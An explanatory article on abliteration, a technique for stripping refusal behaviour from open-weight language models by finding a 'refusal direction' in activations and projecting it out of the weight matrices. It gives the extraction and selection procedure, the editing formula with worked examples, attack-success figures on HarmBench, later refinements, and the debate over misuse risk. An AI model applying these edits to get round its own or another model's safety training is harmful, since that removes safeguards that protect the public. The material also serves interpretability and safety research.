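# Abliteration: removing refusal from open-weight language models by editing their weights

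## What abliteration is and which parts of a language model it changes

Abliteration is a way of making a language model stop refusing requests by changing some of its weights, the numbers it computes with. It works on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, calls it a "fine-tuning-free weight edit", meaning that nobody retrains the model. Instead, someone runs the model on a few hundred prompts, compares its internal state on requests it refuses with its state on requests it answers, and edits a few weight matrices so that the difference largely disappears. People can copy and run the edited model in the same way as the original, but it answers many requests that the original refused.

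### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or hold a conversation. To get a chat model, developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements about which answers are better. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of fine-tuning as a model that is both helpful and harmless.

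Most refusal comes from this stage. Workers show the model which prompts to decline and how, and it learns to give a high probability to openings such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" when a request resembles the ones they marked as harmful. WXXI News reports in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that some harmful requests still get through, while users complain that models refuse innocuous ones, which is known as over-refusal.

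Abliteration removes a model's refusals but does not teach it subjects missing from its training. FailSpy, the pseudonymous developer who named abliteration, saw results consistent with this when editing two families of models. Phi-3, whose developers chose its training text very carefully, stopped refusing after the edit but still could not produce the material it had previously refused. Llama could produce it, having been trained on far more varied text before its developers trained it to refuse. FailSpy offers this as an observation, not a thorough test.

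### Why publishing the weights matters

People can use a closed model such as ChatGPT or Claude only through an interface that its developer runs. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that this lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what. The developer can also add other checks, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) or a separate filter that screens what users type.

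Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out the system prompt and filters, and the developer cannot recall the file. The only safeguard that reliably comes with the download is the one in the weights, which WXXI News compares to the knobs and dials of a machine. The same billions of numbers produce recipes, code and refusals, and anyone who has the file can change them. The file contains no separate set of rules or switch for refusal. Because the method requires access to a model's internals, it does not carry over easily to closed systems, as The Irish Times reported in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

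### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current open-weight chat models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model's embedding matrix, in effect a large table, maps each token to a vector, which is a list of often several thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen.

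Each layer has two parts. Attention draws in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one token's vector at a time. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, Arditi and colleagues give the two steps as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big),$$

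where $x_{1:i}$ stands for the vectors of all tokens up to and including the $i$-th. (The formula leaves out some details, such as the rescaling of vectors inside each layer.) The running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A layer passes information to later layers only by adding to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

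Abliteration uses measurements of a model's activations to determine how to change its weights. The weights are the entries of the model's matrices, and they are the same for every prompt. The model computes its activations, which include the contents of the residual stream, from the text of each prompt.

### Removing one direction

A vector with two numbers is an arrow on squared paper. Take the arrow $x = (2, 1)$, two squares to the right and one up, and a direction given by an arrow of length one, $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. How far $x$ reaches along that direction is its component, which one gets by multiplying matching entries and adding: $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. To remove the component, subtract two lengths of $\hat r$ from $x$. This leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, an arrow at right angles to $\hat r$, which reaches no distance along it at all. The general rule, for vectors of any length,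 is

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r .$$

Arrows in the residual stream have thousands of entries instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same. With so many directions, removing one leaves nearly all of the space available.

In each of 13 chat models, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction of this kind that controlled refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers named it the refusal direction for these effects, but they concede that it may represent something closer to "harm" or "danger". Later work gives mixed evidence on whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal.

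There are two ways to take the direction out. Directional ablation applies the subtraction above to the stream while the model runs, at every layer and every token. Weight orthogonalization gets the same result in advance by changing the weights so that nothing writes along the direction to begin with. Since the stream is a sum, it has no component along $\hat r$ if none of the terms has one. It is therefore enough to correct the matrices that write to the stream:

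- the embedding matrix, which supplies the starting vectors, and the positional embedding matrix in models that have one;
- the output matrix of the attention part of each layer;
- the output matrix of the MLP in each layer.

Any constant offsets (biases) that the layers add need the same treatment. A model with 32 layers and no positional matrix has 65 matrices to edit, one embedding matrix and two for each layer. The matrices that only read from the stream, such as those that set how much each earlier token counts in attention, stay unchanged. Some people edit fewer matrices. For example, *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) describes the method as a change to only the attention and MLP output matrices.

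Abliteration, in its original form, is weight orthogonalization with the refusal direction. The change is saved in the model file, so anyone who downloads the file can use the edited model without knowing anything about directions or matrices.

### Jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning

People could get around refusals before 2024. The oldest method is the jailbreak prompt, a request worded so that the model answers what it would otherwise decline, for example by presenting the question as part of a film script or a poem. Because it changes only the input, it can also be used on closed models, but the user has to repeat the work in every conversation, and the provider can adjust its filters in response. For these reasons, *What does abliteration actually cost*, a 2026 forum post that measures one popular edited model, excludes jailbreak prompts and focuses on whether an ordinary enthusiast can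 get a model that does not refuse in the first place.

Some jailbreak prompts and abliteration may affect the residual stream in similar ways. Arditi and colleagues used a string of characters that made a small Qwen model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The string lowered activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. They acknowledge that they tested only one string on one model, but the result suggests that some jailbreak prompts suppress, for one conversation, the same refusal signal that abliteration removes by editing the weights.

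Fine-tuning changes the weights, and it can remove refusal as well as add it. The trainer shows the model examples, computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error on them (the gradient), moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. According to the same forum post, Eric Hartford had by 2023 released a model fine-tuned on a dataset from which he had removed the refusals. Removing refusal from an existing chat model by fine-tuning requires harmful requests with answers to them, whereas abliteration requires harmful requests and some harmless ones for comparison, without answers.

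Fine-tuning and abliteration differ less clearly in price. The Combating Terrorism Center commentary calls fine-tuning the cheapest route, and reports that less than $200 of it cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about one percent. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of their edit, on a model of that size, at under $5. Either cost would deter almost nobody. The methods differ more clearly in access, because abliteration requires the model's weights, while fine-tuning also works on some closed models whose providers sell it as a service. The commentary cites a case in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for a few dollars, removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model.

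The distinction between the methods has since become less clear. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, the default in version 2.0 of the editing tool Heretic, solves an optimisation problem for each matrix it changes instead of finding a refusal direction. Young still counts it as abliteration because it doesn't involve end-to-end gradient training of the model.

### Where the method and the name come from

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues first published the finding on 27 April 2024 in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The work grew out of two AI safety research training programmes. In 2023, team member Nina Panickssery had proposed looking for a linear refusal direction, and Andy Arditi came up with the idea of building the ablation into the weights. The team wanted to understand how refusal works inside a model,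 and they presented the edit as a sign that such understanding has practical uses and that current safety training is brittle.

Hobbyists took up the technique within weeks. FailSpy adapted the researchers' code, packaged it as a library and began publishing edited models. People were then calling the technique "orthogonalization" or "orthogonal activation steering", and FailSpy wanted a label for his own uploads. He chose "abliterated" because AI papers already use "ablation" for removing any part of a system to see what happens. He later said, "I didn't expect it to become the name for the method". Petrov explains the word as a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

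Maxime Labonne introduced the term to the wider public when he announced a tutorial on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, on 4 June 2024. The tutorial, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024), is dated 13 June. The researchers' full paper followed on 17 June, and NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, published it later that year. In his announcement, Labonne called the method "basically fine-tuning without retraining". He also pointed out that the same procedure can change other traits, such as a model's conversational tone. Removing refusals is still its main use.

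### What people disagree about

Defenders of edited models argue that users should decide what a model on their own machine will answer. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, told NPR that AI models are tools and that "this very small set of entities", the large AI companies, now decides what is acceptable. FailSpy makes a more practical argument. He works with biomedical and chemistry specialists who have no use for disclaimers, and he says therapists and security testers are in the same position. He also asks whether the barrier should have been there at all if a well-phrased plea for trust is enough to get an answer.

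Critics think the privacy that makes these models attractive is also dangerous. The Combating Terrorism Center commentary, which generally favours open weights, describes an edited model on private hardware as close to an ideal terrorist technology because it needs no account, keeps no log a company could inspect, and has no provider who could cut off access. Samuel Hunter, of a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries more about the models' tone than the information they provide. He told NPR about edited models that cheerfully encourage a bomb plot, and asked how that affects someone who has no other company.

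Others focus on what a model is able to do rather than whether it refuses, because a model can only do harm it is capable of. Arditi and colleagues lean partly this way. In 2024 they judged that their method did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals and the models of the time posed relatively little danger, though they expected the danger to grow. On this view, the decisions that matter are what goes into the training data and how capable a model is when its developer releases it. The Combating Terrorism Center commentary accepts that capability limits the harm but draws the opposite conclusion, because capability rises with every generation and willingness to help is the part developers can still control. How long limited capability keeps the risk low depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, a gap that the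 International AI Safety Report, as cited by WXXI News, puts at less than a year.

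## How a refusal direction is found and projected out of the weights

In a method published in 2024, Arditi and colleagues run a chat model on harmful and harmless prompts and record how its residual stream differs between them. This gives them many candidate directions. They pick one by testing how removing or adding each direction changes the model's behaviour, then project it out of the weights with a one-line formula. The models they tested all came out before mid-2024, and later tests on newer models have had more mixed results.

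### The two sets of prompts

The team estimated the direction using 128 harmful instructions drawn at random from three public safety collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023). They used another 32, from the validation set of HarmBench, to choose among the candidate directions. For each step they used the same number of harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests such as writing a Memorial Day speech. None of these prompts appeared in the later tests. When choosing and testing directions, the team dropped harmful prompts that the unedited model was likely to answer and harmless ones that it was likely to refuse.

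In this design, the harmful prompts are mostly the ones the model refuses, so a difference between the two sets could reflect the harmfulness of the requests, the model's refusal, or both. Some later researchers instead sort prompts by whether the model refused them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares refused with non-refused prompts from a single collection, and Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, compare prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered. This measures refusal more directly, although refused prompts will still tend to be the more harmful ones.

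### Difference-in-means

Chat software wraps each user message in a fixed template. The template adds a few tokens after the instruction to close the user's turn and open the assistant's, and these tokens are the same for every prompt. The model processes them after the whole request and before it generates any of its reply. Arditi and colleagues recorded the residual stream at these tokens, at the start of every layer.

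For each layer $l$ and each template token $i$, they averaged the recorded vectors over the harmful prompts, averaged them again over the harmless prompts, and subtracted:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)}_{\text{harmful mean}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)}_{\text{harmless mean}}$$

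Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the residual stream for prompt $t$, and $|D|$ is the number of prompts in a set. This method is called difference-in-means. Averaging over 128 prompts largely cancels the effects of each prompt's particular topic, length and wording. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels what the two sets have in common, such as every prompt being an instruction in English. The result captures whatever differs systematically between the sets, which may include more than refusal if they also differ in tone or subject.

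Suppose a model's residual stream had only two numbers per token, with a harmful mean of $(4, 3)$ and a harmless mean of $(1, -1)$. The difference is $r = (3, 4)$. Its length, the distance between the two means, is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the example direction from the previous section. The hat marks a vector of length one, which the formulas for removing a direction require.

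A real model produces one such vector for every combination of layer and template token. Llama-3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, so there are 160 candidates.

### Choosing one candidate

The candidates are far from interchangeable. A direction can separate two kinds of prompt very well and still have nothing to do with whether the model refuses. The experiments in *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) give a clean example. They present matched requests in three forms of wording, and the model's activations already differ by form at layer 1. At that depth the difference reflects the wording. A difference-in-means direction begins to predict refusal well only much later: its AUC on held-out prompts first passes 0.95 at layer 31, and it reaches 0.996 to 0.998 between layers 50 and 55. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused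 prompt scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Arditi and colleagues therefore judged each candidate by its effect on behaviour. To do this for hundreds of vectors they needed a quick test of refusal that did not require the model to write out full answers. Each model family tends to open its refusals with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They added up the probabilities that the model gives to these openings as its first token, called the sum $P$, and took the log-odds:

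$$\text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

The metric is positive when the model is more likely than not to open with a refusal, negative when it is less likely, and zero when the odds are even. They then computed three scores for every candidate direction.

- The bypass score is the average refusal metric on harmful prompts with the candidate removed from the stream. Lower is better, since it means that removal stops refusals.
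- The induce score is the average refusal metric on harmless prompts with the candidate added to the stream. It had to be above zero, so that adding the direction makes refusal more likely than not.
- The KL score compares the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts with and without the removal. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The team threw out any candidate that scored 0.1 or more.

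They chose the candidate direction with the lowest bypass score among those that passed. The search took about an hour for models with 70 billion parameters or more, and less for smaller ones.

They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers. Directions in the stream there correspond closely to particular output tokens, so removing one could suppress refusals simply by preventing the model from writing "I". As a check, they asked the edited Llama-3 8B to repeat one of its standard refusal sentences. It did so word for word, although it no longer used the sentence to decline requests.

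The chosen directions' scores varied widely between models. Llama-3 8B had a bypass score of −9.7, or about a 1 in 16,500 chance that a reply to a harmful prompt opens with a refusal token. Alibaba's Qwen 72B scored −4.2, or about 1 in 70. Llama-3 70B narrowly passed the induce test with a score of 0.13, meaning that adding its chosen direction made a refusal opening only slightly more likely than not. Gemma 7B and Llama-2 13B came within a hundredth of the KL limit.

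### Why layer and position matter

The best layer varied by model, from about a quarter of the way through the stack in Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters in Qwen 72B. The best position was the last template token, just before the reply, in nine of the 13 models. In the other four it was an earlier token, which in both Llama-3 models was the one marking the end of the user's message.

Other groups have also found that results are sensitive to where the direction is taken from. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) tested a related method on ten models and reports that a badly chosen layer either has no effect or makes the model produce nonsense, and that layers near the middle of the stack work best. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that for many models, especially the Qwen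 2.5 family, most difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large to be usable. The best place can also depend on the purpose, even within a single model. For Llama-3 8B, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses one layer and token position for adding a refusal direction and another for removing it.

The direction may also represent different things depending on the token position where it is extracted. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), extracted a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Their interventions affected the two separately, and a model could still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppressed its refusal. This suggests that the residual stream reflects the decision to refuse more closely at the template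 tokens than at the instruction.

The template tokens are a sensible place to look in an ordinary chat model because its first word usually determines whether it refuses. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and the decision to refuse can form at any point in it. Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted directions from the end of the prompt and from the chain of thought in four such models. Removing them increased compliance with harmful requests, but less reliably than in the 2024 chat models.

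### Removing the direction while the model runs

With a direction chosen, directional ablation removes it from the stream:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T} x$$

This is the subtraction from the previous section in matrix notation, where $\hat r^{\mathsf T} x$ is the component of $x$ along $\hat r$. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every token, after both the attention part and the MLP in every layer, so that anything a later part of the model added along the direction was removed before the next part used it.

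In the two-number example, the harmful mean $(4, 3)$ has a component of $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.8$ along $\hat r$, and the harmless mean $(1, -1)$ has a component of $-0.2$. Ablation sets both components to zero, which moves the harmful mean by 4.8 and the harmless mean by only 0.2, to the same point, $(1.12, -0.84)$. They coincide because the two means differed only along $\hat r$. The averages at that layer and token therefore no longer give later layers a way to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, although individual prompts still differ in other ways.

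The reverse intervention, activation addition, adds the full difference $r$ to the residual stream at every token, but only at the layer $r$ came from. Adding $(3, 4)$ to the harmless mean $(1, -1)$ gives the harmful mean, $(4, 3)$, so in later layers a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one. Ablation uses only the direction of $r$, but here its length matters too, because a shorter vector would move the prompt only part of the way.

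Subtracting $r$ could also stop refusals by moving the harmful mean to the harmless one, but it would move harmless prompts to $(-2, -5)$, far from anything the model normally computes. When the team tried this on Llama-3 8B, it cut the refusal rate from 95 to 1 percent, as well as ablation did, but it did more damage elsewhere. The team measured each version's loss in predicting the original model's own replies to harmless prompts, where lower is better. The loss was 0.195 for the original model, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction.

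Marshall and colleagues argue that a component of zero along $\hat r$ doesn't quite correspond to "no refusal", since harmless prompts in the example average $-0.2$. Their method removes the component and then adds back the average harmless value, which moves the harmful mean to exactly $(1, -1)$. The difference is small in the example but can be large in a real model. One recurrent (non-transformer) network produced meaningless characters with plain ablation and readable text with the corrected version.

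### Building the subtraction into the weights

Weight orthogonalization makes the same subtraction permanent. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T} W .$$

Take a two-by-two matrix in the example model:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat r = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column of $W$ is an arrow that the matrix can add to the stream, scaled by one of its inputs. The product $\hat r^{\mathsf T} W$ gives the component of each column along $\hat r$. For the first column it is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, and for the second $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3$. Multiplying $\hat r$ by this row of two numbers gives the part to remove:

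$$\hat r\,(\hat r^{\mathsf T} W) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.8 \\ 1.6 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both columns of $W'$ are now perpendicular to $\hat r$. For the first, $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times (-0.6) = 0$, and the second is the same with the signs reversed. The edited matrix therefore writes nothing along $\hat r$ for any input. For the input $(1, 0)$, the original matrix writes $(2, 1)$ to the stream and the edited one writes $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is also what remains after removing the component along $\hat r$ from $(2, 1)$. For the input $(1, 1)$, the original writes $(3, 4)$, which lies entirely along the refusal direction, so the edited matrix writes $(0, 0)$.

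The general proof takes one line. Since $\hat r$ has length one, $\hat r^{\mathsf T}\hat r = 1$, and so

$$\hat r^{\mathsf T} W' = \hat r^{\mathsf T} W - (\hat r^{\mathsf T}\hat r)\,\hat r^{\mathsf T} W = 0 .$$

With a longer or shorter arrow the two terms would not cancel.

The matrix $\hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T} W$ has rank one, which means that its columns are all multiples of the same vector, $\hat r$. In the example, the columns $(1.2, 1.6)$ and $(1.8, 2.4)$ are both multiples of $(0.6, 0.8)$. One column and one row of numbers are therefore enough to specify the whole edit. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights, but 8,192 numbers describe the edit. The edit can still change nearly every weight, but it leaves the part of the matrix's output at right angles to $\hat r$ unchanged.

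### Why the weight edit equals ablation

Let $x_{\text{pre}}$ be the stream just before a matrix $W$ adds to it, and let $t$ be the input to that matrix. After the addition the stream is $x_{\text{pre}} + Wt$. Ablation then removes the component along $\hat r$, and rearranging the terms gives

$$(x_{\text{pre}} + Wt) - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}(x_{\text{pre}} + Wt) = \big(x_{\text{pre}} - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}x_{\text{pre}}\big) + \big(W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}W\big)\,t .$$

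If ablation has removed the $\hat r$ component from everything written earlier, the first bracket is just $x_{\text{pre}}$. The second bracket is $W'$, so the ablated stream is $x_{\text{pre}} + W't$, which is what the edited matrix produces without any intervention. The same reasoning applies to each addition in turn, from the embedding matrix, which writes to an empty stream, to the last layer. This is why Arditi and colleagues could measure the effect of ablation at run time and treat the result as the effect of editing the weights.

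The argument holds only if the edit covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Some tools leave the embedding matrix unedited, so the starting vectors keep whatever component they had along $\hat r$, and the edited model only approximates ablation.

The other condition is that each matrix's output goes into the stream unchanged. Young points out that several recent families, Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, first normalise the output, multiplying each entry by its own learned factor (the gain) and rescaling the whole vector. Suppose that the gains in the example were 1 and 2. The edited matrix writes $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat r$, but the stream receives a multiple of $(0.8, -1.2)$, which does. The component would stay at zero for every input only if all the gains were equal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the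 effect of this step in OLMo. Adding up the contributions of the model's parts without the normalisation overshot the true total by a factor of about three, and including it brought the two into agreement. Llama 3.1, which normalises only the inputs to each part, needed no such correction. The plain formula therefore does not completely remove the direction from models that normalise outputs, but aiming the edit at the direction as it stands before the gains fixes this.

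### The two causal tests

A difference in activations between refused and answered prompts shows only a correlation. To test whether the direction causes refusal, Arditi and colleagues changed it in 13 chat models and observed the effect, using one direction per model, chosen as described above. The models are four from Qwen, two from Yi, two from Gemma, three from Llama 2 and two from Llama 3, and they range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

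The first test measured how often each model refused 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, before and after the direction was removed. A text search checked each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and Llama Guard 2, a classifier model from Meta, judged whether the reply was safe. The original models refused nearly all the requests, and removing the direction sharply reduced refusals across the models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 percent, and the share judged safe from 97 to 15 percent. Fine-tuning the same model instead on 243 harmful requests with answers brought the two figures to 0 and 8 percent.

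The two scores measure different things, so they can disagree. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B politely explained that the Earth is round, which counts as both a non-refusal and a safe answer. An edited Qwen 72B opened its reply to another request with a stock refusal, then gave the harmful material anyway. The 15 percent of safe replies from the ablated Llama-3 8B are therefore not all hidden refusals, since some are answers that contain nothing harmful.

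In the second test, they added the direction while the models answered 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, and the models began to refuse them. Asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful", and it turned down a request for a list of verbs as "illegal and unethical". Nothing in the prompts could have provoked these replies, which is evidence that the added direction produced both the refusals and their made-up justifications.

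The direction also seems to exist before safety training. For four models with published base and chat versions, the team measured how strongly each version's activations lined up with the chat version's refusal direction. The base models do not refuse, but their activations lined up with the direction on harmful prompts and not on harmless ones, much as the chat models' did. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning uses a representation the model already has instead of creating one. This fits their caution that the direction may represent something like harm, which the chat model has learned to respond to by refusing.

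### Results on HarmBench

To compare the weight edit with other ways around refusals, the team used HarmBench's test set, which has 159 harmful requests and its own classifier. The attack success rate is the share of replies that the classifier marks as carrying out the harmful request. Under HarmBench's rules, each model runs with its default system prompt, but anyone running an open-weight model can delete that prompt, so the team measured the edited models with and without it. The last column shows GCG, an attack that searches for a separate string of characters to append to each request.

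| Model | Original | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | not reported |

On the Qwen models, a single edit for all prompts worked about as well as an attack tailored separately to each request. On Llama 2, the result depended heavily on the system prompt. The edited 70-billion-parameter model complied with fewer than one request in twenty when the system prompt was included, and with more than three in five when it was left out.

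The content of the system prompts doesn't seem to explain the difference between Llama 2 and Qwen. Llama 2's prompt has long instructions to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, whereas Qwen's only describes it as a helpful assistant. But when the researchers gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, the results changed little: Qwen 7B went from 79.2 to 75.5 percent and Qwen 14B from 84.3 to 78.0. They then tried 12 system prompts on the 7-billion-parameter model of each family. Llama-2 7B varied much more from prompt to prompt, averaging 30.0 percent with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen 7B averaged 76.7 percent with a standard deviation of 5.9. They concluded that Llama 2 may follow system-level instructions more closely than other families, but left the question open.

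The Llama 2 figures show that an edit said to "remove refusal" can do so when the model runs without a system prompt but fail to when a cautious one is added. They also suggest that instructions in the prompt can still lead an edited model to decline, or at least to avoid harmful content, through some mechanism that does not depend on the removed direction.

### What "a single direction" does and does not mean

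Arditi and colleagues call their direction necessary for refusal because the models mostly stopped refusing the test requests without it, and sufficient because adding it was enough to cause refusal. These interventions don't show that it is the only direction with these effects, or that everything the model represents about refusal lies along it. The selection procedure couldn't have shown this either, since it was designed to return one vector per model. The researchers describe the paper as "more of an existence proof" for such a direction than a careful study of how to extract it.

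Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients, rather than averaged activations, to search for other directions that stop refusals when removed and strengthen them when added, without changing harmless answers. They found several such directions, and cones of them, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone contains every direction made by adding a few basic directions in any positive amounts, like the wedge between two arrows but in more dimensions. Every direction in these cones controls refusal. The researchers also found that even two directions at right angles can interact, because removing one can change how strongly the other appears in later layers. Under a stricter test that rules out such interactions, they still found more than one direction.

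These findings can be reconciled with the original result. If refusal depends on several components working together, removing any one of them may be enough to stop it. Ablating a single direction would then work even though refusal also depends on other components.

The direction also depends on which kind of refusal the prompts elicit. The harmful prompts used in 2024 covered only safety refusals, but chat models also decline requests that are too vague to answer, that ask for something they can't do, or that treat them as if they had a body. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 such categories. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so the directions partly overlapped. Adding any one of them still had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts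 more often, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

Ablating the safety direction largely ended safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were vague, impossible or treated the model as human. A direction computed from all 11 categories together suppressed refusals much more widely. Most people who edit a model want to remove safety refusals, and one well-chosen direction was enough for that in the three models tested, all from 2023 and 2024. It has not always been enough in newer models. In Young's comparison of successive releases, the newer model kept up to 37 percentage points more of its refusals than its predecessor after direction-based edits, though the difference was close to zero in some pairs.

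## Variants that refine the direction, use several, or use none

Since 2024, hobbyists and researchers have proposed more than a dozen changes to the procedure that Arditi and colleagues published. Most respond to one of two complaints. The first is that the difference-in-means direction contains other things besides refusal, and removing those damages the model for no gain. The second is that one direction is too few, because part of what makes a model refuse lies outside it. A more recent method, arbitrary-rank ablation, doesn't estimate a direction at all.

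The evidence for these methods is uneven. In a November 2026 review, Young notes that two of the best-known refinements, projection and norm preservation, appear mainly in blog posts. The case for arbitrary-rank ablation comes largely from a pull request, a proposed code change to the editing tool Heretic. The other methods come with papers, some by a single author who tested only small models.

### Cleaning the direction

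The simplest refinement adds one line of arithmetic. *Projected Abliteration* (2025), a blog post on Hugging Face, splits the refusal direction $r$ into a part that lies along the harmless mean and a part at right angles to it. Only the part at right angles goes into the edit:

$$r_{\text{proj}} = r - (\hat\mu \cdot r)\,\hat\mu ,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the harmless mean scaled to length one.

In the running example, the harmful mean is $(4, 3)$, the harmless mean is $(1, -1)$, and $r$ is $(3, 4)$. Multiplying the matching entries of $r$ and the harmless mean and adding the products gives $3 - 4 = -1$, so $r$ has a small component pointing opposite to the harmless mean. Removing that component gives $(3.5, 3.5)$, which is at right angles to $(1, -1)$. Ablating this new direction leaves the harmless mean unchanged and moves the harmful mean to $(0.5, -0.5)$, which points the same way as the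 harmless mean but is half as long. Plain ablation moved both means to $(1.12, -0.84)$. Each layer rescales the vectors it reads, so a difference in length alone may matter little to later layers.

The blog's author measured the same lean in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, and interpreted it as a push away from compliance. The author argues that someone who wants the model to comply has no reason to change how it represents ordinary helpful behaviour, and that doing so could damage answers that were already fine. The author also says it is unclear whether the discarded part is an unimportant difference between the two sets of prompts, something that refusal needs, or noise from a limited sample.

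A developer of another editing tool objected in the comments. The developer doubted that a model would learn to represent "towards refusal" and "away from compliance" separately, because training pairs harmless prompts with helpful answers and harmful prompts with refusals, and never includes an example of one without the other. When the developer tried the projection, an automated search for good edits ended with slightly worse scores, though the developer did not take this as proof that the idea was wrong.

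The post's evidence is a single edited copy of Gemma 3 12B, which answered harmful test prompts but still added disclaimers. The post gives no refusal counts. The author clipped extreme activation values before averaging, because without that step, plain abliteration left the model unable to write grammatical sentences. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the clipping.

Projecting a direction out of a matrix reduces its norm, or overall size, and norm preservation corrects for this. In the earlier example, the rows of $W$ had lengths of about 2.24 and 3.16, which fell to 1.13 and 0.85 in the edited matrix $W'$. Young explains that such changes shift the scale of the model's activations, and that magnitude-preserving abliteration (MPOA) restores the rows to their original lengths.

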